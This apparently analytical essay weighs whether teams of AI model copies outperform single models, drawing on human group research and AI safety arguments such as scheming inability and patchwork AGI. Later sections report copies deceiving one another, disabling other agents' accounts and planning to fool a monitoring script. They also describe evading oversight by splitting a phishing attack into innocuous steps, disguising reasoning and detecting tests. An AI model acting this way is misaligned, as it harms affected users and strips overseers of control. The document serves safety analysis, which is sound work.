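Other products also give the main agent more freedom to direct its subagents, though their developers may not have trained the models specifically for this. In Anthropic's dynamic workflows, the main agent writes the program that starts the others, whereas the prompts of the 2025 research system fixed the number of subagents. Researchers now treat this freedom as part of the definition of a swarm. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, the orchestrator chooses each subagent's role, model, tools and context during the task.

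*ArcticSwarm* (September 2026), a research system, still relies on hand-written rules. An ordinary program changes a subagent's role, tools and instructions with each assignment. The program also keeps the orchestrator from submitting its report until all tasks are finished and all agents are idle, or a time limit runs out. It then has the answer audited. If the audit finds, for example, two unverified claims or one contradicted claim, the orchestrator has to take another turn. Rules like these mostly check the work, and a developer may want to keep them even if the orchestrator plans well, because a model that plans badly may also be bad at checking.

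Epoch AI was therefore largely right that models would take over the division of work, but it is less clear that teams will become as common as it expected. It believed that most economically valuable tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, but gave no measurements to support this. K3's score also suggests that the benefit a team gets from spreading a long context over several copies can shrink quickly.

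### Is one copy still the weak model?

If a company has trained a model so that teams of its copies succeed, each copy is harder to call weak than an unmodified one, because the ability to work in a team is partly in the copy's own weights.

One answer is that a model is its weights, whatever program runs them. This works well for a frozen model in a hand-written scaffold. The copies of gpt-4.1-mini in the Towers of Hanoi experiment were as weak as before, and the million correct moves were due to the scaffold people had built around them. By this definition, a trained orchestrator and its frozen workers count as two models. Moonshot's training runs show what a retrained model can do with unchanged helpers, and Sakana's show what a small model can do with strong helpers.

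A copy trained jointly with other copies might do badly alone because it has learned to leave the checking to them. Its low score would accurately measure how it performs alone, but would be a poor guide to what the same weights can do when many copies run together.

The unit could instead be the deployed system, including its tools, permissions and number of copies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) tends toward this view. It counts multi-agent systems as frontier AI in their own right and notes that the boundary of the frontier changes with tools, permissions and operating conditions. On this view, K2.5 with subagents and K2.5 without them are two systems, so their different scores are unsurprising. This approach suits trained orchestrators, and it suits joint training even better, because a test of the whole team measures what the training was meant to improve.

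But the system's abilities include whatever people have written into the scaffold. MAKER as a whole can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but that doesn't show whether its model could have found the strategy. It can also be hard to tell where a system ends, since a Claw Group may contain people and other companies' models. K2.5's weights are public, so anyone can use them to build a system that Moonshot has never tested.

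Whether to evaluate the model or the whole system arguably depends on the question. A customer choosing a product needs to know what the deployed system can do. Someone who wants to know whether a model can plan has to test the model itself, without a human-written plan. For a frozen model in a hand-written scaffold, that means asking the copies to find the strategy themselves. For a trained orchestrator, it means keeping the workers the same and comparing the orchestrator before and after training. For copies trained jointly, it means testing them both alone and together.

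A company could easily abuse this flexibility by advertising the team's score and citing a single copy's score when asked about risks. It should therefore state before the test whether it is evaluating the team or a single copy, and keep to that choice.

An equal-budget comparison with a jointly trained team should match training as well as test-time tokens, because the team's copies have received training that an ordinary single agent has not. The single agent should start from the same model and receive the same amount of training for working alone. If it performed as well as the team, the improvement would have come from the training and not from the number of copies.

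## Human groups and organisations as evidence

No single person can build an airliner, because nobody knows enough about engines, wings, software and metal fatigue, and one lifetime would be too short to make all the parts. Yet companies build airliners with thousands of employees, most of ordinary ability. If an organisation can do what none of its members can, perhaps a well-organised group of ordinary models could too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the idea further with "collective superintelligence", a system of many lesser minds that far outperforms any existing system.

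Aircraft makers show that an organised group of people can be more capable than any of its members alone, but not how much of their success comes from organisation. They also have specialists, wind tunnels, test pilots and a century of earlier designs. Experiments on small groups remove most of these advantages by giving groups and individuals the same problem.

### Groups that beat their best member

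In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave students puzzles in which the letters A to J stand for ten different numbers. On each trial, the students proposed a sum such as A + B, received the answer in letters, guessed what a letter stood for and learned whether they were right. They tried to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

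Suppose ten letters each stand for a different digit from 0 to 9, and the answer to A + B is DG. Then D must be 1, because two different digits never add up to more than 17. Longer sums can reveal more. The ten digits add up to 45, so a student who adds all ten letters learns in a single trial which letters stand for 4 and 5.

*Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes an experiment with 760 students. Laughlin's team compared each group with the best of an equal number of students working alone, who is much harder to beat than the average student. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best individual and proposed more complex sums, but groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. Pairs did about as well as the better of two individuals.

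Students in these groups could easily check each other's ideas, an advantage that many teams lack. A student who would never have thought of adding all ten letters could see that it worked as soon as someone suggested it. Psychologists call this effect "truth wins", and it resembles selection with a reliable verifier.

Such results are the exception. *The Task Space*, a study led by Xinlan Emily Hu, tested 1,231 people on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. They worked alone, in threes or in sixes. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best of an equal number of people working alone on only five. Depending on the task and conditions, their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better.

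The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had a correct answer that people could verify. Groups also did better when the task had separate parts, and worse when nobody could be sure a solution was right. In Knowledge at Wharton's *when do teams outperform individuals*, for example, groups did well at making words from letters but struggled to write slogans for a product.

Harder tasks don't always favour groups. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had participants assign students to rooms under various constraints. Groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex versions of the task but not on simple ones. But in Hu's later experiment, groups playing Whac-a-Mole did worse relative to individuals as the game became more complex.

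### Ideas from people who work alone

Brainstorming groups usually produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. In a 1958 experiment at Yale, Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four with sets of four people who worked alone and whose ideas were pooled, counting duplicates once. The people working alone produced nearly twice as many ideas.

Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe later found that much of the loss occurs because only one person can speak at a time. They put people in separate rooms and let them speak only when a signal showed that nobody else was talking. These people produced no more ideas than real groups did, even when they couldn't hear one another.

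How well a group seems to do again depends on what it is compared with. When Hu's participants thought of ways to categorise foods, a group had about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. It could have had three or six times as many, depending on its size, if every member had matched the best individual and no ideas had overlapped.

Copies of a model can all write at once instead of waiting for a turn. But pooling ideas works for people because their ideas differ, and the copies in Anthropic's swarms often had the same idea.

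### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. Its 699 participants worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation.

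Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, with 40 groups, a single factor explained 43% of the variation in scores. A group's score on this factor predicted how well it would later play checkers against a computer (r = 0.52). The factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence (r = 0.15) and to that of the most intelligent member (r = 0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions and if the conversation wasn't dominated by a few people.

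The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because with five tasks a single factor would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The average correlation of 0.28 between tasks is enough to produce about 42%.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six samples and concluded that a general factor of collective intelligence explained little of groups' performance on many tasks. They suspected that participants who made little effort had inflated the correlations between tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied to the criticism in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, found strong support for a general factor in 22 studies with 1,356 groups. The best predictor of a group's score on this factor was how its members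 worked together, ahead of their individual skill.

That analysis did not settle the dispute. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams* that it combined only the 2021 team's own studies and left out others, most of which had reached different conclusions. In their own test of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), two of whom were on the 2021 team, reanalysed the same 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and found three factors arranged in a hierarchy.

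Even if the factor is real, it measures how groups perform relative to other groups. A group could come first on every task and still do worse than its best member would have done alone. The research therefore supports the claim that teamwork matters, but not that it lets ordinary members outperform an exceptional one.

### Facts that groups fail to share

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student body president. One candidate had the most good points. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the candidate's good points among the students, so that each saw only some, the figure fell to 18%.

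The groups had the same facts in both cases. But the members mostly talked about what everyone already knew, and many already preferred another candidate before the discussion began. Groups of language models make much the same mistake in the hidden-profile tests described earlier.

Telling the members who knows what doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) gave teams of AI agents the student-president task and two survival exercises, in which the agents rank items by how useful they would be after an accident at sea or on the moon. The teams did at least as well as their average member but worse than their best. In one version of the sea exercise, several agents each had useful information about different items, and the teams used it poorly even when told which agent knew about which items.

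### Diversity and copies of the best agent

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the most able individuals. In a simple illustration of their theorem, a problem has four possible solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Agent X can get from the solutions worth 1 and 2 to the best one but gets stuck on the solution worth 3. Agent Y can improve only the solution worth 3.

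If each solution is equally likely as a starting point, X averages 3.75 points and Y averages 2.75. A second copy of X adds nothing, because it gets stuck at the same solution as the first. X and Y together always reach 4 points, so replacing the second X with a less able agent improves the team.

The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that all agents agree on which solutions are better, that no agent ever moves to a worse one, and that for every solution except the best, some agent can find an improvement. It also assumes that one kind of agent performs best on average but sometimes gets stuck. If a designer draws enough agents from such a population, the top performers will all be copies of that kind. A large enough random group will contain every kind of agent and always find the best solution.

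Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which agents searched for high values on a ring of 2,000 numbers. Each agent had its own set of three distances and checked the numbers that far ahead. In one set of runs, teams of ten random agents averaged 94.5 out of 100, and teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.6.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's "diversity trumps ability" theorem is almost trivial and has little bearing on real teams. The assumptions guarantee that the varied group will find the best solution, while the "best" group amounts to one agent repeated many times. In a real team, even the ten best engineers would differ from one another. Thompson also argued that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness in a search, not of diversity among people.

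But running ten copies of the best model produces something close to that, so Thompson's objection is much weaker for copies of a model than for human teams. The copies do vary a little in their random choice of words, and one may sometimes get past a point where another got stuck.

The assumption that all agents recognise a better solution is harder to satisfy, because it amounts to having a perfect verifier. In Chen's tests, where teams of different models chose answers only by voting, adding weaker models to a strong one usually lowered accuracy.

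### One approval or two

Organisations also have to decide who may approve a proposal. In the 1980s, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of doing this. In a hierarchy, a proposal needs the approval of every level. In what they called a polyarchy, several people decide separately, and one approval is enough, as when an inventor takes an idea to one bank after another.

Suppose half of 100 proposals are good. Each reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones, figures that Li and Hai use to illustrate the theory. If two reviewers judge independently, the results are as follows.

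| Who must approve | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Net gain if a bad one costs half what a good one earns | Net gain if a bad one costs three times what a good one earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 12.5 | 33.8 | 2.5 |
| Both of two (hierarchy) | 32 | 3.1 | 30.4 | 22.6 |
| Either of two (polyarchy) | 48 | 21.9 | 37.1 | −17.6 |

A hierarchy, which requires several approvals, rejects more good proposals than a polyarchy, which requires only one, but it also accepts fewer bad ones. An aircraft maker should require several approvals for a change to the wing, where a mistake could kill people. A firm testing product ideas that cost little to try may do better by letting any one of several managers approve them.

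Both arrangements depend on reviewers who make different mistakes. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, all three rows of the table become the same. Li and Hai found that copies of one model come close to always agreeing, so a second approval by the same model may give little protection.

Li and Hai's committees, most of which mixed different models, did better when the number of approvals required depended on how serious the mistakes would be. Compared with a simple majority rule, this lowered their measure of loss by about 13% even when the calculation assumed independent errors, and by about 16% when it accounted for shared errors.

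### Long reasoning from short contributions

A closer parallel to a team of copies is a group of people who each work on a problem for only a few minutes. In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment called HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". A person has a limited time to answer a question but can put smaller questions to a machine. The machine answers each one exactly as the same person would, given the same time limit and the same kind of machine, so every question can lead to further questions.

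If each person asks ten questions and the tree has six levels below the top, it contains 1,111,111 people. Working 15 minutes each, they would together do about 278,000 hours of work, or roughly 140 years of full-time work for one person.

In HCH, the person at the top and the copies below supply the whole strategy by deciding which questions to ask. HCH therefore resembles a team of model copies more closely than any company does, including in its weaknesses. If the person doesn't realise that a problem calls for statistics, the million copies probably won't either. HCH defines what a tree of copies would do, but it is not evidence that the tree would do it well.

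Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested parts of the idea with people. It called the approach factored cognition, which means splitting reasoning into small tasks that people can do with little knowledge of the whole. In some of its experiments, people answered questions through a tree of short written exchanges, and each participant saw only part of the tree.

In Ought's relay-programming experiment, programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes to read the code and notes that earlier programmers had left and continue the work. About a hundred programmers took part, but the relays solved only a few of the 40 puzzles. Ought considered the trial too small to be more than suggestive, and many puzzles received less than an hour of work in total.

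Nobody gave the relay programmers a strategy, so each had to work out the previous programmer's plan from the notes or start again. The copies that wrote Carlini's compiler also began every session with an empty context, but they had much longer sessions, thorough tests and a standard design they all knew. Ought's result therefore doesn't show that relays fail in general, though it suggests that ten minutes is very short for a task where reading the notes takes up much of the time.

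The 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World" was a much larger experiment in combining short contributions. Kasparov, the world's top-ranked player, played White against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. The World had a day to choose each move. Four young players advised the voters, and people discussed the game on a public forum. The World played very well but resigned after 62 moves. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

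Most of the voters could not have lasted long against Kasparov on their own. Much of their strategy came from Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who suggested an important new idea on the tenth move. Krush collected and organised analysis from other strong players and the forum, and explained her recommendations. The World team followed her recommendations from the tenth move to the fiftieth.

Kasparov's game against the World is evidence that a group can play better than any of its members would alone, but not that a vote among ordinary players produces grandmaster chess. The voters' main contribution was recognising whose advice to follow. The comparison was also uneven, since the World could use chess programs and divide the analysis among many people, while Kasparov could read the World's discussion.

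### Why adding people can delay a project

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360 in the 1960s and described the project's problems in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The book's best-known claim is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn about the project from the people already doing the work, someone has to divide the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

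Suppose three programmers have two months of work left, or six person-months, and three newcomers join. For the first month, the programmers do little except teach. Dividing the work again adds a person-month, which leaves seven. The six people then need about five more weeks, so they finish slightly later than the original three would have. If a year of work had been left, the same newcomers would have saved nearly five months.

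The number of pairs who might need to communicate grows faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three people, 15 for six and 499,500 for a thousand. A hierarchy avoids most of these connections, but then information has to pass through managers, who may leave out something important.

Even two people may gain little from working together. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) compared individuals with pairs on several tasks of differing complexity and found no clear or consistent difference in accuracy, except on a task that involved identifying species.

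Brooks's law applies only partly to copies of a model. A new copy has the same general skills as the others and can read the project's notes in minutes, without taking up a colleague's time. But a copy that starts each session with an empty context has to learn about the project again every time, whereas a person learns about it once and may then work on it for years. Copies also still lose time to coordination, as Cursor's agents did when they all had to wait for the same file.

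### Where people have an advantage over copies

People differ in ways that help an organisation catch mistakes. An engineer who once worked in a repair shop may notice that nobody can reach a certain bolt. Copies of an AI model all have the same training, so if one overlooks the bolt, the others probably will too.

Employees also specialise over many years. A scaffold can assign one copy the role of metallurgist and another the role of lawyer, but this only directs their attention to different things and gives neither new knowledge. But each copy already has some knowledge of far more fields than any employee does, so a team of copies may need fewer specialists.

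Employees and copies also differ in memory. An employee may remember that the company tried a certain alloy eight years ago and why it failed. A copy knows this only if someone wrote it down and the scaffold puts the note into its context.

Finally, people have reputations. Colleagues learn whose estimates are too optimistic, and an inspector who approves a dangerous part can lose their career. Copies with the same weights and instructions have no careers to lose, and they have the same track record, so an orchestrator has no reason to trust one more than another.

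### Where copies have an advantage over people

No company can hire a thousand trained engineers for one day, but the team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean worked for less than 29 hours. Copies can therefore do work that people could do but that would never be worth the effort, such as twenty reviews of the same page.

A developer can also duplicate a copy after it has read the whole project, so that every duplicate starts with the same understanding. Human teams need weeks of meetings to come close to this. If a run goes wrong, the developer can return to an earlier point, change one instruction and see what happens, whereas a company can't repeat a year with a different manager.

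Shared training makes some coordination easier, as it did for the copies that wrote the compiler. Copies also don't compete for promotion or hide mistakes to protect their careers. They can still pursue the wrong goal, as Sumner's copies did when they emptied functions instead of correcting them.

The comparison with human organisations probably underestimates teams of copies on large jobs with many separate parts and a reliable way to check each part, where speed and low cost matter most. It overestimates them where an organisation succeeds because its members know different things or notice different mistakes.

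### Successes that depend on a few people

Some achievements that look collective depend heavily on a few exceptional people. Without Krush and the other strong analysts, the World would probably have lost to Kasparov much sooner. Brooks believed that the design of a large system must come from one mind or a few minds in close agreement. He recommended organising programming teams like surgical teams, with one excellent programmer doing the central work and the others assisting.

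Joe Sutter led the team of about 4,500 people that engineered the Boeing 747. He could not have built the aircraft alone, but someone had to settle conflicts between the parts, for example when a change that improved the wing made the landing gear heavier. Thousands of ordinary employees made it possible to carry out the design, but the 747 is weak evidence that they could have produced that design without experienced designers in charge.

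Groups do better when they make use of their best members. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, compared several ways of getting groups to make decisions. Groups were most likely to outperform their best member when the researchers had used an analogy to lead them to identify that member and build on that person's work.

Other successes depend much less on exceptional members. Laughlin's students could all check a good idea once someone had it, and factory workers can assemble thousands of parts from precise instructions. Teams of copies have also done best under these conditions, when they had a program to check the answers or a detailed plan to follow.

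A company that lacks a good chief designer can look for one among its employees or hire one. No copy of a model is more talented than the others, although one may occasionally make an unusually good attempt. The team can benefit from that attempt only if it can recognise it. Otherwise, the developer has to supply the plan or use a stronger model as the orchestrator.

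## Safety arguments that rest on the weakness of single models

If no copy of a model can plan well, a team of copies may be unable to design a good aircraft or carry out a dangerous plan. Some arguments that current AI is safe rely on this kind of weakness. They mainly concern scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

### The threshold argument

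The argument has four steps:

1. To scheme successfully, a model needs situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and long-horizon agency (the ability to pursue a goal through many steps).
2. Today's single models have too little of one or both.
3. They therefore can't scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe.
4. Their good record is evidence only about models below this threshold.

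Without situational awareness, a model can't tell tests from real use, so it can't choose to behave well only during tests. A model also needs long-horizon agency to carry out a catastrophic plan, because such a plan would probably take many steps, such as gaining access to a system, hiding that access and using it weeks later.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out a version of this argument called "scheming inability". A model can do harm by scheming only if it can think of scheming as a strategy and carry it out in at least some settings. A developer could argue that a model lacks this ability altogether, or at least in the settings where people will use the model, for example because it can't write out intermediate steps there.

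Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims, in its case on misaligned models, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Three outside evaluators, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because the models were aligned. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own report.

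The second step of the argument is becoming less secure even for single models. The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a week, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### When a scaffold supplies the missing ability

The threshold argument also assumes that if no copy can do something, the whole system can't do it either. This assumption fails most clearly when a developer relies on a model being unable to write intermediate steps. As the ball-and-cups puzzle showed, a chain of calls can do step-by-step work that a single pass seems unable to do. A scaffold that passes each copy's output to the next would therefore restore the ability the developer had removed.

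But the intermediate results would then pass between copies as text, which a monitor could read. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* distinguishes reasoning that a monitor can easily detect from reasoning that a model disguises in its outputs and reasoning that never appears in them. Copies that have to reason through messages can disguise their reasoning, but some of it has to appear in the text.

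### Collective superintelligence

The idea that many limited minds could together pass a threshold is older than language models. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an online reference entry, Bostrom's 2014 version requires the group to far outperform every current system across many very general domains. These systems include companies and scientific communities, so a team would have to do much more than outperform one person.

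*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his reasoning about collective superintelligence. A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts. Digital minds have further advantages because people can copy them at will and the copies can share the same goals. Bostrom distinguishes collective superintelligence from quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. His account therefore gives little reason to think that many copies would be good at scheming, which doesn't obviously divide into parallel parts.

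Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A team that can't scheme might still do the research that produces a model capable of scheming. AI research suits teams of copies because it includes many separate experiments with measurable results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If AI speeds up AI research, evidence about the safety of current models goes out of date sooner, even if no team ever schemes.

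### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could reach superintelligent levels as a collection of services, each with a limited task. One of these services would develop new services. Drexler bases this on how AI research already works, with many people and tools each improving some part of the technology. The process could become fully automatic without any single agent that improves itself.

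Drexler also argues that such a collection need not behave like one agent. Under standard assumptions, a rational agent acts as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. But there is no standard way to combine the utility functions of several agents, and services can have opposing tasks, as when one proposes a bridge design and another looks for flaws in it. On this view, a system can combine the abilities of its services without having a goal of its own, which it would need in order to scheme.

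Drexler doesn't consider this a guarantee. Services could interact and produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and people could use them to build dangerous agents.

The argument is also weaker for copies of a language model than for the services Drexler described. He expected developers to save money by leaving out abilities a service doesn't need, so an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. But a copy that translates has the same weights as a copy that plans. Only its instructions and the developer's limits on its tools and information keep it to its task.

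### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task humans routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. AGI is usually imagined as a single system.

Tomašev and colleagues start from the uneven abilities of 2025 models, which could solve very hard problems but made trivial mistakes. Most also had time horizons of under three hours on software tasks. Agents with different tools and scaffolds could make up for each other's gaps. In one example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and an orchestrator writes the report. Tomašev and colleagues expect many such specialists because frontier models are too expensive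 for most tasks, and they expect shared communication protocols to help agents find and use each other's skills.

One concern is that a network of weak models could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a better orchestrator.

The hypothesis is plausible, but Tomašev and colleagues support it with arguments and examples, not experiments. Their financial example depends mostly on access to tools, and one agent with all the tools could probably write the same report. Copies of one model have complementary skills only if their tools or information differ. Better orchestration could cause a sudden jump in capability, but METR found nearly the same time horizon for Opus 4.5 in a simple loop and in Claude Code. Single models have also improved quickly since the paper appeared, so one may reach general intelligence before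 a network does.

Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hires people for narrow tasks as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, as long as the agents alone set the objectives. The teams that wrote the compiler and proved Fermat's Last Theorem don't meet this condition, because people chose their objectives.

### Are small steps safer?

Meyerson and colleagues think dividing work among many copies could make AI safer. If each copy gets one tiny step, as in MAKER, it has access to little information and can't affect much, so a developer can isolate it and audit its work. Copies that work on a step independently have fewer chances to collude. Small models can do most of the steps, which avoids harmful behaviour that may arise in more powerful models. They suggest this could reduce the risk of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

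This is convincing for the Towers of Hanoi, where the researchers knew the right answer to every step. Even there, a person would need about 2,900 hours to check every move at ten seconds each, so programs or other models would do most of the auditing in a large system.

The claim is much weaker when models also make the plan. Suppose one copy lists a company's administrators, another writes a polite email about an expired password, and a third builds a login page in the company's colours. Each task looks routine to an auditor who sees only that step, but together they make an attack that steals passwords. Drexler suggests watching which services a system combines. A system that organises food production, for example, should trigger a warning if it uses a service that can help make neurotoxins.

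Delegated planning also weakens the other safeguards. The instance that divides the task has to see all of it, so developers can't restrict it to a narrow view. A weak planner limits the whole team, so developers will often give the planning role to the strongest model they have. Isolating the copies may not prevent them from acting together, since copies often make the same choice without communicating.

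The news recommender built by teams of Claude Opus 4.1 is direct evidence against the claim, because giving each agent a narrow task led to more misinformation than giving one agent the whole job.

Dividing the work can still help with safety, because people can inspect a written plan and restrict what each copy may do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the interactions in a network may be easier to regulate than the thinking inside one model. They propose markets in which every agent has a verified owner and automatic circuit breakers stop activity that grows suspiciously fast. But they warn that agents could act in such volume that human reviewers can't keep up. The layers of protection they propose also work well only if the layers fail in different situations, which is doubtful if copies of one model both do the work and monitor it.

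### What a team would have to gain

A team can complete much longer tasks than one copy without gaining the long-horizon agency that scheming requires. In the compiler project, files, tests and a person's goal kept the work going for two weeks, so no copy had to plan that far ahead. A secret goal would have no such support, and because each session starts with an empty context, the copies would have to leave notes about it that a monitor could find. Without notes, every copy would have to arrive at the same goal and plan by itself. A copy that could do this reliably would already have much of the awareness and planning ability that the threshold argument assumes it lacks.

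More attempts can make harm more likely even if no copy becomes more capable. Suppose a model tries something harmful in one session out of 10,000. If sessions are independent, a project with 2,000 of them has an 18% chance of at least one attempt. For some harms, such as breaking into a computer, one success is enough, and the target system serves as the verifier because it either lets the attacker in or doesn't. The threshold argument gives little assurance of safety here, because the harm may not require a long plan or much secrecy.

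A secret plan is harder to hide when it takes many sessions. If 50 sessions must each avoid a noticeable mistake, and each does so 95% of the time, the plan stays secret only about 8% of the time. Voting could reduce the mistakes, but the copies would have to organise the vote without anyone noticing.

Situational awareness is probably easier to combine. One copy may notice that the customer records look invented, another that emails never get a reply, and a third that the system clock is wrong. Each clue is weak, but an orchestrator that receives all three could conclude that it is being tested. In the hidden-profile experiments, most models did badly at combining scattered facts, but groups of Mythos 5 usually succeeded.

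Copies can also behave worse together without gaining any ability. When Anthropic gave copies conflicting instructions for rewriting the same program, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some disabled the others' accounts or disguised harmful code as another agent's work. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to pass its program off as a rival's version so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it running. In many runs, the copies later apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a person to decide. Conflict between agents can therefore lead a model to deceive even when it is not scheming against its developer, and a test of one copy working alone would not reveal this.

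### Testing models and testing teams

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which builds on the patchwork hypothesis, describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is. Anthropic states the main claims of its risk report in terms of models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar case from a year earlier. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and it extended that conclusion to future models within a stated scope.

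Evaluators take scaffolds into account. METR has measured time horizons with several scaffolds, including Triframe's small hierarchy, so some of its results already describe a team. But METR's measure leaves out work that splits into independent pieces, so a swarm could become much better at finding security holes without its time horizon getting longer.

Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities with 45 agents tested a whole team on a potentially dangerous ability, although Anthropic presents it as research on how agents coordinate. Much of the team's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to search. The test is therefore evidence that a team can do a larger amount of this work, and weaker evidence that it can find vulnerabilities that a single copy could not.

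Some assessments may capture the effect of teams indirectly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic judged their capabilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff members. Staff who use teams of agents may have included the teams' work in their answers, but 16 colleagues are a small and not very independent sample. Measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research would also include the work of teams, but wouldn't separate their contribution from that of better models.

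Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would look for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across many fields. This comparison would be informative only if the single agent had the same tools and budget as the group. A test of the threshold argument would also have to include covert tasks, such as hiding a flaw in a program while a monitor watches, and the copies would have to make the plan themselves.
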